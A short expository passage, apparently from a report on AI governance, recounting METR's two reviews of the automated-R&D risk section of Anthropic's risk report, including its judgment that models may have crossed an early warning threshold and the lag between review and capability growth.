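METR has also disagreed with Anthropic about the risk from AI that automates AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered the models that existed on July 15. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

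METR had much better access for this second review, including private data, but still could not say definitely whether the threshold had been crossed. METR also reported, in a related assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, that the company's researchers were very uncertain about what the evidence meant. The review came out on November 5, which was 16 weeks after the date it concerned. At the pace METR measured that month, the time horizons of the best models double in about the same time.
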